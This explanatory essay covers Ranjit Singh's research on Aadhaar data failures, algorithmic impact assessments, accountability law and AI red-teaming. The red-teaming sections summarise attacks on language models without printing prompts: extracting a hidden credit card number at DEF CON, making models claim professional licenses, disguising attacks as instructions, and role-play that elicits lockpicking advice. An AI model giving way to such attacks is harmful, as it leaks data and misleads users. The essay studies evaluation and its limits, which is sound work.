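# Ranjit Singh on Algorithmic Impact Assessment and AI Evaluation as Sociotechnical Practice

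## Ranjit Singh's work and the ideas behind it

Ranjit Singh is a social scientist who studies how people live with data systems and artificial intelligence (AI), and how institutions check those systems for harm. He directs AI on the Ground, a program at the New York research institute Data & Society. Since 2021, Singh and various co-authors have argued that measuring how well an AI system performs is only part of judging it. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, who does the testing and who is accountable for the results.

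Singh trained in science and technology studies, which examines how technical work and society shape each other. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Cornell University on Aadhaar, India's biometric identification system. At Cornell he also helped develop the Digital Due Process Clinic, which Data & Society describes as supporting people who are struggling to get databases to represent them fairly. He was a postdoctoral scholar at Data & Society by October 2021, when the institute published *Postdoctoral Scholar Ranjit Singh To Receive CSCW 2021 Best Paper Award* (2021), and was later a senior researcher there. According to his current Data & Society profile, his newest subject is the use of AI tools in science and how they affect scientists' reasoning and standards of evidence.

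Singh did nearly all of his work on AI evaluation with co-authors. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a Data & Society report on algorithmic impact assessment, lists him third of five authors, after Emanuel Moss and Elizabeth Anne Watkins and before Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) has seven authors, and the first two listed, Singh and Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, contributed equally. Singh's earlier research on Aadhaar is the work most clearly his own.

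### Aadhaar and the "low-resolution" citizen

Aadhaar gives each person who enrolls a 12-digit number and links it to ten fingerprints, two iris scans, a photograph, and the person's name, age, gender and address. Enrollment began in 2010, and by 2021 the database covered more than 1.25 billion residents. The government hoped to give an identity to people who had no papers, and to reduce corruption in welfare by cutting out middlemen. In *Seeing Like an Infrastructure* (2021), Singh and Steven Jackson, an information scientist at Cornell, followed what happened when officials began to use the system to distribute food aid.

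Singh did eighteen months of fieldwork in three rounds between June 2015 and March 2018. He sat in on meetings and joined Right to Food activists as they surveyed households in Chandigarh and Delhi. The study also draws on more than 100 interviews, in English and Hindi, with Aadhaar's designers, Supreme Court lawyers, activists, charity workers and residents.

The paper's main idea is that records of people, like images, vary in resolution. High-resolution citizens have data that matches their lives, so services tend to work for them. Low-resolution citizens have data that is missing, wrong or in the wrong category, and they struggle to claim the same entitlements. Singh and Jackson describe a spectrum along which a person can move. They also warn against treating high resolution as good in itself, because it means more surveillance in a criminal investigation, and some people have reason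 to stay low-resolution. Singh described the underlying question to Route Fifty as "What does it mean to turn a person into a data record?" in *When people become data records, 'low-resolution' citizens struggle* (2021).

A person can lose resolution at any of three steps. The first is enrollment, where manual laborers and the elderly often had fingerprints too worn to record, and homeless people had no address to give. The second is "seeding", when someone adds the Aadhaar number to another database, such as the list of families who qualify for cheap grain. The third is authentication, when a machine checks the identity of a person who has come to claim something. Errors at one step can cause problems at the next. One Delhi charity let homeless people enroll under its own address in the south of the city. A former fieldworker worried that a man who had slept in North Delhi for twenty years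 might then have to travel to South Delhi to collect his rations or vote.

The clearest case is an elderly couple in Chandigarh, called Shravan and Rekha in the paper, who used to buy subsidized food at a local ration shop. In September 2015 the city replaced the food with cash, paid into the Aadhaar-linked bank account of the eldest woman in each family. The money would arrive only if the Aadhaar number was correct in both the ration database and the bank's records. The couple's ration shop closed, and when Singh met them in late December, no cash had come. Shravan said they could not afford market prices and so ate less, and Rekha brought out their empty food canisters from the kitchen.

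Many others were in the same position. Early in 2016 the city's food department reported that 24.8% of eligible families had not received their payments because of faulty links between Aadhaar numbers and bank accounts. Singh and Jackson relate that in March 2017 researchers from the University of California, San Diego found a transfer failure rate below 1% in official records, while around 20% of beneficiaries reported receiving nothing. Both figures could be accurate, because activists had met people who were checking the wrong account or had not checked at all. The database counts such a payment as a success even though it has not helped the family buy food. The same researchers found that the share of beneficiaries who preferred cash to grain rose from 35% to 65% over about fourteen months, so the new scheme suited many of the people it reached.

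In Delhi, the fault lay in the record-keeping. Early in 2016 the city tried out fingerprint checks in 42 ration shops. An activist told Singh that the data sheet had three columns: people whose fingerprints matched and who got their grain, people who came but whose fingerprints did not match, and people who never came. The middle column was empty for every shop, which gave an error rate of 0%, although even the agency that runs Aadhaar put the rate at about 5%. Officials told activists that the software captured only the first and third columns. People whose fingerprints did not match were therefore recorded as never having come, and the department was planning to cancel their ration cards.

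This is one activist's account, and the study as a whole concentrates on people for whom Aadhaar failed. It cannot show how often the system fails across India and is not presented as doing so. Aadhaar works smoothly for many people, including Singh, as the study notes. The Delhi case does establish that a performance figure depends on what somebody decided to record, and that the figure may leave out the people the system has failed. Even a small error rate also affects many people in a system this large. In an earlier article, Singh (2019) quotes an activist as saying that "Numbers are always against India", with a 1 percent error rate as the example. That would be 12.5 million of the 1.25 billion enrolled residents.

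### What "sociotechnical" means

Singh and his co-authors often call AI systems, and the methods for testing them, "sociotechnical". The word describes a technology together with the people, organizations and settings involved in building and using it. In the Delhi pilot, the fingerprint reader, the software, the shopkeeper and the official who read the spreadsheet all affected who got food, so a test of the fingerprint reader alone would have missed most of these influences.

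The idea is much older than modern AI, and one of its main sources is research on accidents. Singh and colleagues draw in particular on the sociologists Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan for the point that routine practices contribute to disasters.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sets out a theory he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some systems are interactively complex, which means that small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw. Some are also tightly coupled, so that steps follow each other too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to contain a failure before it spreads. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong, and the operators could easily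 have handled any one of them. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by responding as they had been trained to. Over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they rarely happen.

Vaughan's case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. It broke apart because O-rings, the rubber seals between segments of the booster rockets, failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'* recounts that engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Vaughan went to the archives expecting to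 find that people had broken rules, but found that NASA had followed its own procedures. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and each return made the damage look more acceptable. She named this process the "normalization of deviance".

NASA also had people whose job was to catch such problems, and in *System Effects* Vaughan explains why they did not. The formal review before each launch relied on analysis from the same project groups that had already judged the damage safe. The internal safety office depended on NASA for its money and authority, and could not run its own tests. Seventeen years later, the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of similarly accepting damage from falling foam.

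Perrow writes that Challenger was not a true system accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. Vaughan also thinks that both shuttle losses might have been prevented, but she finds the causes in the organization rather than in individual failings. Her account is probably more useful for evaluating AI. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. The trouble was in how the organization interpreted what it knew, and in the checkers' dependence on the people they were checking. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They say testers should examine the company that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's answers. They concede that "sociotechnical" is their own label for an outlook they find in the manuals of military and security red teams, which never use the word.

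*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) treats the testing of AI models as labor that particular people do in particular institutions. It cites earlier work by Metcalf and Singh.

### Accountability as a relationship

Singh and his co-authors take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. It is narrower than the loose use of the word, which often means little more than good behavior. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

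A restaurant inspection has all of these parts. The owner is the actor and the city's health inspector is the forum. The owner has to let the inspector in, show the temperature log and explain why the refrigerator was too warm on Tuesday. The inspector can question that explanation, judge it inadequate, and fine the owner or close the kitchen. Most inspections end without a fine, but the relationship is still one of accountability because for Bovens consequences only have to be possible. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum.

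Now suppose there is no inspector, and the owner posts photographs of the kitchen online. This is transparency, which may help a forum do its work, but nobody in particular has the job of examining the photographs. If the owner invites customers to suggest changes to the menu, that is participation. Bovens also keeps this separate from accountability, because the customers contribute before decisions are made and do not judge them afterwards.

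*Assembling Accountability* concludes from this definition that companies' voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency do not count as accountability, because the same organization is then both the actor and the forum. Bovens is slightly more permissive, allowing obligations to be self-imposed and giving voluntary audits as an example. The two positions are compatible if the results of a voluntary audit go to someone outside the organization who can judge and act on them, so a separate forum matters more than a legal requirement.

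India's food program is a harder case. In May 2019, Right to Food activists filed a formal information request asking how many starvation deaths the states had reported since 2014. They had already started their own list of such deaths after a girl in the state of Jharkhand died when her family, who had no Aadhaar-linked ration card, lost access to subsidized grain. The department replied within five days that no state had reported any. The activists had a right to an answer and got one, but they still lacked most of what Bovens requires of a forum, because the request gave them no power to test the reply or impose consequences based on it.

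### Four ways to check a system

Benchmarks, audits, red-teaming and impact assessments are all called "evaluation", but they serve different purposes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it can be used to compare systems. An audit examines a system against stated criteria, such as a contract, a technical standard or a regulation. (*Assembling Accountability* calls those criteria a "benchmark", in the word's older sense of a reference point.) Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways a plan, organization or system can fail. With generative AI, it usually means that testers prompt a model interactively to draw out unwanted behavior. An impact assessment documents a project, evaluates its possible effects and assigns responsibility for them.

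The table applies each method to an imaginary ration shop with a fingerprint reader.

| Method | The question it answers | At the ration shop |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How does the system score on fixed tasks, compared with others? | How many of 10,000 sample fingerprints does each brand of reader match correctly? |
| Audit | Does the system meet a stated standard? | Does the shop log every failed match, as the rules require? |
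| Red-teaming | How could this go wrong? | What could send a rightful claimant home without grain: worn fingertips, a lost connection, a shopkeeper who cannot work the machine? |
| Impact assessment | What might the system do to people, and who is responsible? | Which families would go short of food, and which office would have to put it right? |

A good result from one method is little evidence of a good result from the others. The reader could top the benchmark even if it is used in a shop with no internet connection. The shop could pass its audit if the rules didn't cover failed matches. Red-teaming might well uncover both problems, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to fix them. Of the four methods, only impact assessment is defined to include assigning responsibility, and even that has force only if some forum can hold the responsible office to it.

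## Algorithmic impact assessment: the 2021 report and what followed

In June 2021, Singh and four co-authors published *Assembling Accountability*, a study of what an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) would need in order to settle, as it ought to, who is responsible for what a system does to people. Few AIAs existed, so they used histories, laws, guidance and finished reports to identify the parts that five older kinds of assessment share. The study provides good evidence of how assessments work and where they go wrong, but much weaker evidence of which design prevents the most harm, because it did not measure outcomes.

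A fiscal impact assessment estimates a city's costs and revenue from a new development. A US developer that builds on federal land or with federal money writes an environmental impact assessment, which documents the likely effects on air, water, wildlife and historic sites. Consultants usually write human rights impact assessments for companies, often after something has gone wrong. EU law requires a data protection impact assessment when an organization's use of personal data puts people's rights at high risk. US federal agencies write a privacy impact assessment when a new system collects information that identifies people.

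The consequences of a finished assessment vary widely. An environmental agency can refuse or delay a permit, and a European data protection authority can inspect an organization and fine it. A company that commissions a report on its own human rights record decides for itself which findings to act on.

### Harm from a system that works

An algorithmic system can cause harm both when it fails to work as specified and when it works exactly as specified. Singh and his co-authors call this the "specification dilemma" and illustrate it with facial recognition. It is less accurate for some demographic groups, and false matches have led to wrongful arrests, jail time and lasting damage to people's reputations. Other errors have kept people out of their apartment buildings or off the platforms where they earn a living.

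A vendor could reduce all of these harms by making the system more accurate. But a system that never made a mistake would let the police identify everyone at a demonstration, which might discourage people from attending. It would also make it easier to watch minority communities that have already lived under heavy surveillance. An accuracy test would not detect these problems, because testing a system against its specification can't reveal whether the specification itself is harmful.

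For this reason, the report separates harms, which are the adverse consequences people experience, from impacts, which are measurable stand-ins for those harms that institutions can act on. In its example of a hiring algorithm, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply for jobs through a screening tool. The tool wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 300 of the women, so the error rates are 10% and 30%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The vendor then adjusts the tool until it wrongly rejects 300 of each. An assessment that tracked only the gap would record a complete success, because the gap is now zero. But 300 qualified women still lose their chance at a job, and so do 200 more men than before. Cutting the women's error rate to 10% would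 also have closed the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show whether a fix helped anyone.

The report also gives a real example from 2018, when Facebook hired the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility to assess its part in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants visited the country and interviewed roughly 60 people. They described effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but never used the word "refugee" or a synonym. No outside body could make them add what was missing or make Facebook follow their recommendations.

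### Who answers, and for what

Somebody has to choose which stand-in to use, and the same five authors took up this problem in a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed", meaning that each helps to create the other. There is no agreement about which effects to measure until someone has to answer for a system's effects, but that person has nothing definite to answer for without an agreed measure.

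In 2016, for example, the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to decide whether to permit a large mixed-use development, and it wanted to know whether the city could afford it. The council's consultants therefore wrote a fiscal assessment that expressed the effects on schools, street safety and local jobs as costs and revenues in the city budget. A school board making the same decision would probably have asked for different numbers. Metcalf and colleagues see a particular danger for AIAs, because organizations may settle on metrics that make sense internally but are far removed from the harms people experience.

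Who must answer to whom clearly affects what gets measured. *Assembling Accountability* makes a stronger and less convincing claim, that without accountability relationships there are no impacts to measure. This is true if an impact is by definition something for which an institution can assign responsibility, but it describes some actual cases badly. The Gender Shades project, led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, compared the accuracy of several companies' facial recognition services across race and gender. It did so without an official forum behind it, and its findings then helped create public pressure on the companies.

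*Assembling Accountability* argues that voluntary audits are useful even though they fall short of its definition of accountability, and that internal audits are likely to supply much of the material for any serious AIA. Outside auditors such as journalists and academics can judge a system in public, but the company does not have to respond to them. An outside auditor hired by the company gets better access but answers mainly to the company.

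More auditing does not necessarily solve the problem. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score the risk in reports of child abuse, and several outside experts have examined it. Two ethicists, working at the designers' request, assumed that a high score would lead to helpful intervention. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks interviewed families and found that some avoided voluntary help because each contact with the agency might raise their score. Singh and his co-authors think that only a legitimate forum with real power can bring such conflicting accounts together. Such a forum could end the argument, but it would need more than power to judge whose evidence to believe.

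In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, an essay published with the report, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept that companies will inevitably do some of the assessing themselves. They think the worst case is that companies "get to choose the metrics". In that case, the vendor in the hiring example could truthfully report its gap of zero.

### The ten components

The 2021 report identifies ten components of the five older assessments that an AIA would also need. It lists several ways each can fail, and the table gives one per component.

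| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or norm gives the process force | The law is so vague that companies regulate themselves |
| Actor and forum | Who must answer, and to whom | Both belong to the same organization |
| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment | Broad exemptions let companies avoid it |
| Time frame | When the assessment happens, and whether anyone repeats it | It comes before the important design choices |
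| Public access | Who can read the results | Too much stays secret |
| Public consultation | Who gets a say | Officials hold a consultation but ignore it |
| Method | How assessors gather and judge evidence | Developers fill in a checklist without studying real effects |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the industry's goodwill |
| Impacts | What they measure | A common metric leaves out some harms |
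| Harms and redress | What happens for people who suffer harm | They have no way to report a harm that the assessment missed |

The report's environmental case shows how the components work together. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko Petroleum sought to build dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres of northeastern Wyoming. The land was federal, so the National Environmental Policy Act, the source of legitimacy, required an assessment. Anadarko was the actor, and the forum was the federal Bureau of Land Management, which had to decide on a permit before construction could begin.

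Anadarko hired Big Horn Environmental Consultants as the assessors. Their fieldworkers recorded the condition of the air, soil and water, and looked for vulnerable species and for historic and prehistoric remains. The consultants used decades of research into gas development to predict the impacts, which they graded by severity. They compared Anadarko's plan with a smaller version and with no construction. They recommended ways to limit the damage where they could, and recorded the damage that would be permanent. The bureau made the document public, invited anyone to comment, and issued the permit after weighing energy production against conservation.

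Environmental law also lets people harmed by a project seek redress in court if its assessment is inadequate. A court found the assessment for the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate, for example.

Even so, the Wyoming case is an imperfect model. The company under assessment hired the assessors. The authors call the result an environmental impact statement, but the document they cite is titled "Environmental Assessment", which in US practice is usually a shorter review. They also acknowledge that US agencies and courts have often failed to protect Black, Brown and Indigenous communities in this process.

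Suppose the project is a hiring tool instead of a gas field. In most of the United States its vendor needs no permit, so no agency has the chance to refuse the project. Assessors also have no site to visit. A biologist can sample a stream before drilling begins, but the tool's effects are spread across thousands of applicants who never meet and may not know why they were rejected. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, point out that harm can also arise from several separately managed systems acting together. Assessors would have much less research connecting measurements with harms, and the vendor could change the tool after the assessment was finished.

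### A framework without a design

*Assembling Accountability* does not prescribe any one arrangement of the ten components. Data & Society explains that governing bodies, systems and affected communities vary too much for a single model to work. Co-construction is another reason, since nobody can fix the right measures in advance for every case if they depend on who must answer to whom. The report also argues that affected communities should help design the process.

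A regulator could use the framework to find gaps in a proposed law, as the report does. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required large companies to assess certain systems but let them decide whether to publish the results. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act relied heavily on developers to attest to their own compliance and gave the public few chances to challenge a system's purpose.

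The framework is less helpful to a regulator who has to write the law. It does not rank the components, so a regulator cannot tell from it whether wide public access makes up for a dependent assessor, or which failures make an assessment worthless. *Assembling Accountability* asks what would make an AIA "complete enough" and leaves the question open. It also relies heavily on consensus, although a company and the people it rejects have conflicting interests. The report acknowledges this conflict and describes the definition of an impact as a contest over power, but it does not explain what should happen if the parties never reach consensus.

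In Moss and colleagues' account of environmental law, Congress first created the duty to assess impacts, and lawsuits, research and public argument filled in the details over several decades. They come close to recommending the same for algorithms. They ask lawmakers to require assessments, with thorough documentation of the whole process, and to encourage methods that industry does not determine alone. This proposal is more usable than the ten components by themselves, though it means accepting that early assessments will be poor. Data & Society later set up an Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab to pilot ways of doing the work.

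### What companies may do with the duty

Any such law would have to work inside the companies it regulates. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, examines this problem in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Companies have most of the knowledge needed for an assessment, so they will inevitably help govern themselves.

Selbst identifies two goals for an AIA. The first is to make developers think about social effects early, while changes are still easy to make. He expects this to work only in organizations that feel a social obligation, because others will treat the assessment as a matter of compliance. The second is to record what developers decided and why. He thinks these records could justify the law whatever a company's motives, because legislators currently know too little about how design choices lead to harm.

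Singh and his co-authors also warn that when a law lets companies choose how to demonstrate compliance, the result can be superficial box-ticking. They differ from Selbst mainly in emphasis. For them, an assessment without a forum falls short of accountability, while Selbst sees value in a weaker law that at least gives legislators information for writing the next one. Selbst's case seems sound as long as the information leaves the company, since legislators learn little from records that stay in its files.

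Selbst also takes seriously the objections that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law and could waste it on a stopgap, and that some uses, such as facial recognition, may call for stricter rules immediately. The second objection fits the specification dilemma well, since documenting a system would not remove the harm if its purpose is harmful.

### The laws in practice

In 2019, before *Assembling Accountability* appeared, Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees government spending, began to require AIAs for automated decision systems that federal agencies use. Data & Society described the assessment in 2021 as an electronic questionnaire that asked, for example, whether the effects of a decision were reversible, and turned the answers into a risk score. Critics objected that agencies were reporting on themselves and that nobody could see how they had reached their answers. The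 Department of National Defence decided that it did not need an AIA for a tool meant to increase diversity in hiring, because the tool did not make the final decision. The warning about exemptions in *Assembling Accountability* applies here, since many harmful systems only score or rank people and leave the final decision to a human.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. A 2026 amendment has delayed the rules for most of these systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This presumably delays the duty to assess as well. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole act takes effect. In *A Frozen Clock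 and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the act demands too much and that the delay doesn't fix this, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real". There will be little evidence on whether these assessments are too burdensome or achieve too little until companies and public bodies have to do them.

A 2024 Colorado law would have required impact assessments for high-risk AI systems from June 30, 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before the original took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops both the impact assessments and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

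The replacement law's main duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). They may have little force at first because the AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's rules in court, and LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that a court stay on enforcement covers the new law too.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) meets some of the ten components better than others. Its legitimacy comes from a statute, and it separates actor from forum because companies that build or use automated tools answer to the state attorney general. But until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before taking action. The law also gives individuals no new right to sue.

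The catalyzing event is the use of a tool that materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, education, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Tools that only score or rank people are included, which closes the gap that Canada's defense department found. There are still exemptions, including for fraud prevention and advertising. The time frame has two deadlines: a company must tell people about the tool before it influences a decision about them, and must explain the tool's role within 30 days of an unfavorable decision.

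Several components are missing from the law, which does not require public consultation about a particular system, an independent assessor or a method for measuring effects on groups. A developer must describe a tool's training data and known limitations to the business that uses it, but not to the public. This lack of public disclosure removes much of the benefit that Selbst expects from documentation.

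The law is strongest on redress. People can correct false information about themselves, though not the tool's scores or predictions. They can also ask for a review by a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable". In the invented hiring example, each of the 300 women could learn that a tool had played a part in her rejection and ask for someone to look at her application again, even if nobody had counted how many women there were.

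## Red-teaming as a means of accountability, 2023 to early 2025

While legislators argued over impact assessments, the White House and the largest AI companies turned to red-teaming. It was the first accountability process mentioned in the 2023 agreement between the White House and seven leading companies. Singh and various co-authors studied the method over the next year and a half. They found that it is good at exposing particular flaws in a model, but reveals little about how much harm the model causes and does not oblige anyone to repair that harm.

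### The DEF CON event

In August 2023, the computer security conference DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming contest in Las Vegas. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, provided language models. More than 2,200 people tried, in 50-minute sessions, to make the models fail in 21 specified ways. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number, and another was to get a model to claim a professional qualification, such as a therapist's license. Friedler, Singh and colleagues report in their October 2023 policy brief, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, that each challenge drew more than 1,000 submissions. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as showing a real vulnerability. The credit card challenge drew more than 2,000 submissions, and in more than 1,000 of them a model revealed the number.

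These figures show that a crowd could get around the models' safeguards fairly easily, but not that the models failed half the time. Players scored points for making a model misbehave, so most conversations in which the model behaved well presumably never reached the judges. The organizers had also fixed the 21 challenges in advance, so the contest could not reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. Some participants therefore did not consider it real red-teaming.

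A week later, in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) praised the event for letting amateurs try work that professionals usually do inside companies. Blili-Hamelin worked for a community partner of the contest, so they were not detached observers. But they warned that red-teaming "is not a plan", because it only finds flaws in plans that already exist.

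The organizers had sorted the challenges under the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The essay argues that red-teaming can help with only one of the five principles, that systems should be safe and effective. The other four concern discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human alternative. For example, a tester might catch a model describing one group of people as less valuable than another, but that doesn't help someone a hiring tool has already rejected.

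### From contest to policy

According to the October brief, red-teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw. A leaked credit card number meets this condition, but an "unfair" answer often does not. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) later called these two kinds of risk "consentive" and "dissentive" in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*.

Friedler and colleagues recommend that red-teaming accompany impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, and that outsiders have transparent access to the system. They also recommend that organizers say what their exercise cannot assess and that, before it begins, they have the staff and money to fix the problems it finds.

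In December 2023, Metcalf and Singh published *Scaling Up Mischief*, a paper on red-teaming and the distribution of governance, in the Harvard Data Science Review. Singh explained the appeal of red-teaming at scale in a Siegel Family Endowment interview, *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*. Governments and companies want checks that can keep up with the vast number of conversations people have with models, and anyone who can write a prompt can help. Singh sees a danger of "a false sense of safety", because more things can go wrong than testers can ever try.

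Singh also described how companies might be held to account. A company would do the testing, and a regulator would judge whether it had done so properly, much as the US Food and Drug Administration judges a drug company's evidence. Courts would check regulators who became too sympathetic to the industry, though Singh acknowledged that courts often reject claims about harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a raised risk of identity fraud. In Bovens's terms, red-teaming is then part of the account an actor gives, and a forum still has to judge it.

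For a time, US policy seemed to be moving in this direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 called for red-teaming by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards. Singh thought the standards mattered because without them a company could do almost anything and call it red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The EU's AI Act still requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing.

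### Twenty-six interviews

Singh and colleagues published *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* on February 9, 2025, less than three weeks after the revocation. They interviewed 26 people, surveyed the research literature and observed three public events. One was the DEF CON contest. At another, in January 2024, election officials and other experts tested five models' answers about elections. At the third, in February 2024 in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants red-teamed AI and also tried out uses for it in Black life.

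The researchers found their first interviewees through their own networks and then asked them to suggest others. This is a reasonable way to learn what practitioners disagree about and why, but it can't show how common any opinion is. The study also did not measure whether red-teaming makes models safer. Most interviewees were professionals. Only three were community college students from the DEF CON event, and one more had attended the Tulsa event. All but one of the interviews took place in 2023, when the practice was young, and it may have changed since.

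Interviewees gave four reasons why generative AI is hard to evaluate:

- A model accepts almost any input and can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, so testers can check only a tiny share of them.
- Developers do not fully know what is in the training data. This makes it hard to predict what a model has learned, or to tell whether a test question is new to it.
- People use the same model for many purposes, including some that its developer never considered and for which no benchmark exists.
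- A model receives its developer's instructions and its user's messages in the same space, so a user can disguise an attack as an instruction.

These are good reasons to want something besides benchmarks, but they don't show that red-teaming works. The first three also make red-teaming harder. An industry practitioner, whom the study calls Paras, compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result is probably right but a negative one is only weak evidence that the person isn't infected.

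### Is it red-teaming?

Red teams in the military and in computer security use three broad kinds of method. In alternative analysis, someone builds the strongest possible case against the prevailing view. In a simulation, people act out an attack or imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. In a vulnerability probe, which interactive prompting most resembles, they look for real weaknesses in a working system.

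Singh and colleagues want AI red-teaming to recover the rest of this tradition by examining the organization as well as the model. One security practitioner they interviewed asks who made a model, what it will connect to, and whether somebody could replace the copy on a public website. Similarly, before the Challenger launch, scrutinizing how NASA's managers reasoned would probably have achieved more than testing the O-rings again.

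Some interviewees objected that most of what AI companies call red-teaming is not red-teaming. Will Pearce, a cybersecurity practitioner, said much of it was "just scanning for normal things" that developers should have checked before release. In Pearce's view, red teams exist to find what nobody has considered. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that testing a finished product misses the early, critical analysis that was red-teaming's original purpose.

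Singh and colleagues reply that professions regularly argue over their boundaries, and that the meaning of red-teaming in AI is still open to experiment. They share much of Pearce's objection, but they also worry that rigid standards would make red teams predictable. Their position is sensible for researchers but less helpful to a regulator. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* calls the term's definition "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity, and a company could satisfy a vague legal duty to red-team with a few days of prompting.

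A law could avoid the argument by specifying the work required instead of relying on the term "red-teaming". An appendix to the 2025 study would help, because it lists twelve choices that organizers make, including what they test, who leads, how much access testers get, who pays them and who sees the results. Under these categories, the DEF CON contest was an open competition that tested models, with their owners' consent, for failures specified in advance.

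### Who should do the testing

The study distinguishes three kinds of expertise. People with AI expertise know how developers build models and where those models tend to fail. Domain experts know a field where people use the models. Roxana Daneshjou, who works in both medicine and machine learning, said that good scores on medical licensing questions do not really reflect the practice of medicine. Cultural experts draw on their own experience to recognize what a particular group would find wrong or offensive.

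A community college student at DEF CON, who chose the name GNAReddy for the study, gave an example of cultural expertise. She asked a model about her small home town in India, which she said even Google had no information about, and got a general answer without specifics. Singh and colleagues call this a hallucination, meaning an invented answer, but her description could equally fit a vague one. Either way, she could judge the answer better than most of the people who built the model. A system that depends on records serves her town badly when those records are thin, as it does the low-resolution citizens in Singh's Aadhaar research.

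Zhì, an expert on AI governance, objected to the trend toward wider participation, complaining that companies were using people "off the street" with no training in testing and asking why anyone should trust their results. There is some evidence for this worry, since researchers at Anthropic found that some paid crowdworkers saved time by writing one template for an insulting question and changing a word or two each time.

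Singh and colleagues reply that other kinds of expertise can also contribute. They quote Grace, an academic auditor, who felt that experts like herself were less representative of the people who would use the tools. *Reality Check* (2025) also argues that public testers can find failures and uses that experts would not anticipate.

Which side is right depends on what the evidence is used to show. If a model reveals a credit card number, the failure is real whoever typed the prompt. But a claim that a model is safe, or that one failure is more common than another, requires a carefully designed test. Zhì's objection is strong against such claims but weak against GNAReddy's example, which is meant to show only one gap in a model's knowledge.

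### Attacks and ordinary use

Even expert red-teamers have trouble measuring the harm a model does in everyday life. Unlike most users, they behave like adversaries. Paras said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users".

Suppose a red team finds two faults in a chatbot. An elaborate role-play makes it explain how to pick a lock in 40% of attempts, but only ten users a day try anything like it. The chatbot also gives the wrong dose when answering 1% of plain questions about medicines, and a million people a day ask one. The first fault would look far worse in the red team's results, but it would produce four bad answers a day, compared with 10,000 from the second.

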